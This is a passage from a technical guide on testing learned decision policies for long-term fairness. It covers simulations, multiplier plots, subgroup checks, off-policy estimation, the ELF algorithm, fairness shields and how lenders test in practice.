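| Policy | Approved in A and B | Approval gap | Profit per head | Change in A's mean score | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20%, 90% | 70 points | 0.38 | +10.5 | +47.25 |
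| Demographic parity | 90%, 90% | 0 | 0.22 | −4.5 | +47.25 |
| Approve everyone | 100%, 100% | 0 | 0.07 | −8.25 | +43.5 |
| Approve only the top 2% | 2%, 2% | 0 | 0.01 | +1.05 | +1.05 |
| Lottery with a 90% chance | 90%, 90% | 0 | 0.06 | −7.4 | +39.2 |

The approval gap is the same for the last four policies. The parity lender makes the same decision as the approve-everyone policy for nine applicants in ten, which should make a tester suspicious.

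Comparing the policy with a lottery that has the same approval rates shows how much the policy uses its information about applicants. Here, careful selection leaves group A's mean score about three points higher than a lottery would. In the first lending example, by contrast, the bank that approved 40% of both groups lowered group A's mean score by 5 points, while a lottery at that rate would have lowered it by only 3.2. The bank therefore selected worse than at random in group A, although it selected perfectly in group B. To detect this, the tester has to make the comparison separately for each group.

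Comparing a policy with a baseline trained without the fairness term shows whether the term has any effect. In a hiring simulation by Cimpean and colleagues, an agent trained only on performance already scored close to perfect on every group fairness measure, so a good score after adding a fairness term would be little evidence that the term worked. A policy can also score well on individual fairness by giving nearly everyone the same decision, such as refusal. In the researchers' fraud-detection simulation, an agent that leaves most transactions unchecked treats similar customers alike, so they warn that its individual fairness score may be misleadingly good.

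### 3. Run well past the training horizon

An agent trained on 200-step episodes gets no reward for what happens at step 201, so the tester should run it several times longer, until the measure from step 1 stops changing. The longer run catches policies that postpone harm, and harm that builds up slowly. If the deployed system will keep learning, the tester should run it both with learning on and with the policy frozen.

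The tester should also recompute fairness over periods that training didn't use. FAReL, a framework by Cimpean and colleagues, calculates fairness over a sliding window of recent decisions, or over a history in which older decisions count for less. Cimpean and colleagues point out that fairness over one window doesn't guarantee fairness over shorter stretches within it or over longer periods. In the fraud simulation, window length strongly affected which combinations of performance and fairness the agent could reach. In hiring, it had less effect, mostly on individual fairness.

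FAReL also trains one network to produce a set of policies, none of which beats another on every objective. A bank could use this set to see how much performance it would lose for each improvement in fairness. But the set covers only the objectives the designer supplied, so the tester should calculate the step 1 measure for every policy in it.

Because results vary randomly between runs, testing a policy takes more runs than researchers usually make. Several of the studies described so far used ten. *FairSense* keeps adding simulation runs until the 95% margin of error is below 5% of the average result. If the standard deviation across runs is as large as the average, this takes about 1,540 runs.

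### 4. Plot the multiplier and the constraint

The tester plots the multiplier, the gap it controls and the step 1 measure on one time axis.

If the multiplier falls to its floor and stays there while the step 1 measure gets worse, the criterion is too easy to satisfy. This happened with the true-positive-rate penalty in Eutopia. If the multiplier stays at its cap, either the learner can't meet the constraint or breaking it still increases the learner's return at the maximum penalty. If the multiplier keeps rising and falling, the final policy depends partly on when training stopped, so the tester should check policies saved at several points.

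A fixed fairness penalty has no multiplier to plot, so the tester can retrain the policy with the penalty's weight doubled and see which group's decisions change. If the gap shrinks only because one group gets fewer loans, the penalty is levelling down.

### 5. Change who is counted

The tester recomputes the fairness metric for everyone who was in the population on the first day, including people who have stopped applying, and then for those people alone. This detects gaps between groups that closed because people left.

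*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that overrides decisions to keep the gap between groups' rates within a limit. The paper sets the gap to zero when a group's rate is undefined, so if every member of group A stops applying, the recorded gap for that period is zero. A tester should report such a result as missing.

Next, the tester compares subgroups within each group. One of the populations that Cimpean and colleagues simulate has, per 100 applicants, 40 Belgian men, 40 Belgian women, 15 foreign men and 5 foreign women. Suppose an employer hires 8 of the Belgian men, 9 of the Belgian women, 3 of the foreign men and none of the foreign women. It has hired 20% of men and 20% of women, so the gender gap is zero even though it rejected every foreign woman. Researchers use the term gerrymandering for cases like this, where equal rates between groups hide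 unequal treatment of a subgroup.

Cimpean and colleagues recommend training on individual fairness as well as group fairness to discourage gaming. But when they gave the agent a small extra reward that favoured men, the group measures hardly changed and the individual fairness scores rose. They take this as evidence that the fairness terms protect against a biased reward. It could equally mean that these measures don't detect the bias. Comparing who was hired with and without the extra reward would help settle the question.

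### 6. Vary the assumed dynamics

A result that holds under only one set of assumptions about how people respond may be an artifact of the simulator. *FairSense* automates checking results under different assumptions. The designer lists the uncertain settings and some plausible values for each. The tool simulates many combinations, then fits a regression to find which settings, alone or in pairs, account for the differences in long-term unfairness.

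| Case | Combinations | Simulated runs | Most influential setting | Share of variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | 6,844 | Whether the lender maximises profit or applies equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | 1,780 | Which of two types of model calculates the score | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | 2,304 | Share of incidents discovered outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

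In policing, the most influential setting is one the police department might not know, so it would be worth measuring. In the opioid case, the designer can choose the other model. The method doesn't need every combination of settings. In lending, a sample of 135 that covered every three-way combination of values gave nearly the same ranking of settings as all 768.

*FairSense* finds that the profit-maximising lender is fairer in the long run than the equal-opportunity lender. Its main measure is the largest approval gap during a run minus the gap at the start. A lender with a constant gap of 40 points therefore scores zero, the best possible score, while one whose gap rises from 2 points to 8 scores 6. The profit-maximising lender may do well partly because it starts with a large gap.

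The ranking also depends on the range of values tested. The repayment gain runs from 8 to 20 points and the default penalty from 16 to 40, so a borrower breaks even at a repayment probability between 44% and 83%. The penalty alone explains only 1.4% of the variation, but the break-even point could still matter, because the tested range excludes the value of about 20% in Williams and Kolter's model, where more lending usually helps.

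*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* shows why a bank that checks its model against its own profit might not notice that its predictions for borrowers are badly off. The experiment used a lender that enforces equal opportunity, with a single repayment curve in place of the separate curves for Black and white borrowers. In one version only the lender's calculations used the single curve, and in the other the simulated borrowers followed it too. Over several rounds, the lender's profit changed little in either version, but the average change in each group's scores was more sensitive to the substitution.

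### 7. For welfare functions, shift the zero point and the units

The tester adds a constant to every group's utility, retrains the policy and compares the decisions. In the city budget example, adding 0.1 to both utilities under Nash welfare moves group 1's share from 50% to about 54%. If a shift within the designer's uncertainty about the zero point changes the allocation, the designer should justify the zero point openly.

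The tester multiplies one group's utility by ten. Under Nash welfare (alpha = 1), a change in the policy points to a smoothing constant, a floor or unstable training. With any other alpha, the size of the change shows how much the policy depends on the choice of units. Splitting one group into two identical halves tests how much the policy depends on the grouping.

Two training runs with identical settings can produce different policies, so the tester needs several runs of each version. The tester should count a difference between versions only if it is larger than the usual variation between runs of the same version.

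### Testing a policy on past records

Off-policy estimation uses records of decisions made under an old policy to estimate what a new policy would have done. Repayment records exist only for approved applicants, so a simple comparison of the two policies is unreliable. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* compares two estimators in Liu and colleagues' lending model. The first fits a regression to past loans and applies it to everyone the new policy would approve. It makes large errors at low scores, where the old policy made few loans.

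The second, called doubly robust, starts from the same regression and corrects it. For each applicant it calculates

$$\hat f+\frac{C}{P}\,(u-\hat f),$$

where $\hat f$ is the regression's prediction and $u$ the observed result. $C$ is 1 if the old decision matches what the new policy would do and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the probability of such a match. Suppose the new policy would approve a type of applicant that the old one approved one time in ten. The regression predicts a gain of 30 points, but those who got loans gained only 19 on average. Each of them carries a correction of −11 multiplied by ten, which averages out to −11 over all applicants of that type, and the estimate becomes 19. The method works if either the regression or the approval probabilities are right. In the experiment it had smaller errors for both groups, and it also led to a better choice of thresholds.

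Both $P$ and the correction work only if the old policy was somewhat random. The simulated bank used a cut-off of 620, so the experiment reversed one decision in ten to meet this requirement. A real bank with a strict cut-off has no records of such reversals, and creating them would mean making some loans that are likely to hurt the borrower.

Long-term effects are harder to estimate because the weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. If each of ten recorded decisions about a person was twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, that person's record gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few unusual records can then determine most of the estimate.

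### An algorithm that can decline to return a model

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, avoid long sequences by treating each decision separately and recording one later outcome, such as a person's savings rate two years on. Their algorithm, ELF, chooses a candidate model using part of the records and tests it on the rest. It reweights the recorded outcomes by how likely the new model is to make each decision, then calculates a cautious lower limit for a group's average outcome. If the limit is below the required level, ELF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability that it returns a harmful model is at most δ, which the user sets.

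The amount of data the test needs depends on how often the old policy approved similar applicants. Suppose a bank wants to approve 80% of applicants who each have a 75% chance of repaying, and requires 90% confidence that their average score won't fall. The new policy would actually raise that average by 15 points. If the old policy approved 10% of these applicants at random, each recorded loan gets a weight of 8, and the test needs data on about 460 applicants before the new policy will typically pass. If the old policy approved half of them, about 90 are enough. If it approved none, the new policy can't pass, however many applicants are in the data.

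Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The model predicted who would find full-time work, and the later outcome for both Black and white youth had to be at least as good as under the old model. Across 500 trials, every model ELF returned met both requirements. Methods that enforced parity, equal opportunity or similar criteria failed the requirement for Black youth every time. ELF returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned one in 91% of trials with 4,096. With 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods, but the difference shrank with more data.

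The later outcomes were artificial. In the main experiment, each person's outcome was 0.9 times the model's prediction (1 for work, 0 for none) plus a small random amount that didn't depend on the model. A group's average outcome was therefore at least as good as before whenever the new model predicted work for at least as many of the group's members. Without a separate requirement of 75% accuracy, a model that predicted work for everyone would have passed. The experiment confirms that ELF's statistics work, but provides little evidence about whether ELF would find decisions that help people.

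The guarantee assumes that the world hasn't changed since the bank collected the data, but data on two-year outcomes come from decisions made at least two years ago. The guarantee also covers only one use of the test. If a bank tests ten harmful models on separate data, and each has a 10% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

### Monitors and shields

Once a system is running, a monitor can compare what happens with what the simulator predicted. *FairSense* recommends this as a way to correct the assumed dynamics. A fairness shield can change the decisions themselves. The shield in *Fairness Shields* receives each applicant's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. It plans its overrides so that the fairness gap is within the limit at the end of a fixed period, at the lowest expected cost. The limit is guaranteed in every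 run, while most fairness training controls only the average.

The shield doesn't receive the applicant's other details. Suppose the approval rates of two groups may differ by at most 10 percentage points, and each group has 50 applicants. The bank has approved 25 people in group B and 19 of the first 49 in group A. The shield must approve the last applicant from group A, even if that person will almost certainly default. Cano and colleagues suggest increasing the penalty for an override when the classifier is confident, but their experiments used constant penalties.

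Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replace these abrupt overrides with random ones that become more frequent as the record gets more unfair. In their example, a website shows adverts from two companies that should each get half the space. Suppose the site picks company A 70% of the time, and the shield reverses a choice of A with probability

$$4\,(\mu-0.5)^2,$$

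where μ is A's share so far and is above one half. The shield then reverses 4% of A's adverts when its share is 60%, and 16% when it is 70%. A's share settles at about 64%, because the shield gets weaker as the share approaches one half. To reach 50%, the designer has to aim the shield at a lower share. The paper gives a procedure for finding the least intrusive shield that keeps the share within a tolerated range with high probability and also brings it to the desired range in the long run.

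The main guarantees assume that the site's preference never changes and that each choice is independent of the last. Both assumptions fail when lending decisions change the applicant pool, and the paper's guarantees for changing systems are weaker. Both shields also act only on decisions, so they can't correct a poor fairness criterion. The record of overrides is still useful to a tester, because more frequent overrides mean that the underlying policy is drifting away from the limit.

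### What lenders test in practice

US lenders have had to comply with fair-lending laws for about fifty years. All the regulated lenders that Black and colleagues interviewed had a fair-lending team and a formal testing procedure, though the procedures varied widely. The teams check whether a model's inputs stand in for race or other protected characteristics. For high-risk models, they then compare results between groups. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's.

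In the worked example, this ratio is 1.0 for the demographic-parity lender and 0.44 for the outcome-based lender, so the standard test would flag the policy that helps group A.

Black and colleagues describe no test that follows borrowers to see whether a loan or a refusal left them better off. In the closest test they describe, a lender compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with that group's past default rates. If the model doesn't make the disparity worse, the lender rates the risk as low. But if past lending practices pushed up one group's defaults, for instance through expensive loans, a model that reproduces those higher rates still passes.

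If a model shows a disparity, most lenders look for a less discriminatory one by removing one input at a time and retraining. Several interviewees considered this method outdated. Even when the search finds an alternative, the business side decides whether to use it, and some firms accept no loss of performance.

Group membership is often an estimate. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race, so they infer it from surnames and addresses. One engineer said testing mostly covers race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics. These limits make the within-group checks in step 5 difficult.

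Interviewees said regulators' inspections motivated this work more than lawsuits did. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for unjustified disparities from its main credit-discrimination rule, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law prohibits such disparities. The interviews may therefore describe more testing than lenders do now. They also left out smaller lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices too favourably.

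### Checking the simulations against real data

*FairSense* did not validate its simulations against reality, and the researchers know of no data that would allow it. They note that deploying every version of a system to collect such data would be ethically questionable. They point out that their results agree with earlier analyses by Liu and colleagues and by Ensign and colleagues. But they took their assumptions about lending and policing partly from those same papers, so the agreement is weak evidence that the simulations are accurate.

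The same problem affects much of the lending research. Liu and colleagues assumed score changes of +75 and −150, and the same values appear in the work of Valdrighi and colleagues and in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*. Nobody has measured these values, so the papers can agree because they share the assumption.

A bank can improve on this without validating a whole simulator. The most useful number to measure is the borrower's break-even chance of repayment, which differs widely between Liu and colleagues' model and Williams and Kolter's. A bank with a strict cut-off could compare applicants just above it with those just below, who are almost identical except that only the first group got loans. Credit-bureau records would show both groups' scores two years later. If the loan raises scores by 19 points on average, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of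 100 points, about 450 people on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

This comparison would also include the harm of a refusal, which Liu and colleagues set to zero. But it measures the effect only near the cut-off, and a parity constraint can push lending far below that. For people with much lower scores, the bank would again need random approvals or other lenders' records. Some refused applicants will also have borrowed elsewhere, which shrinks the measured difference. Application records could test Eutopia's assumption that each approval encourages more applications from the same group.
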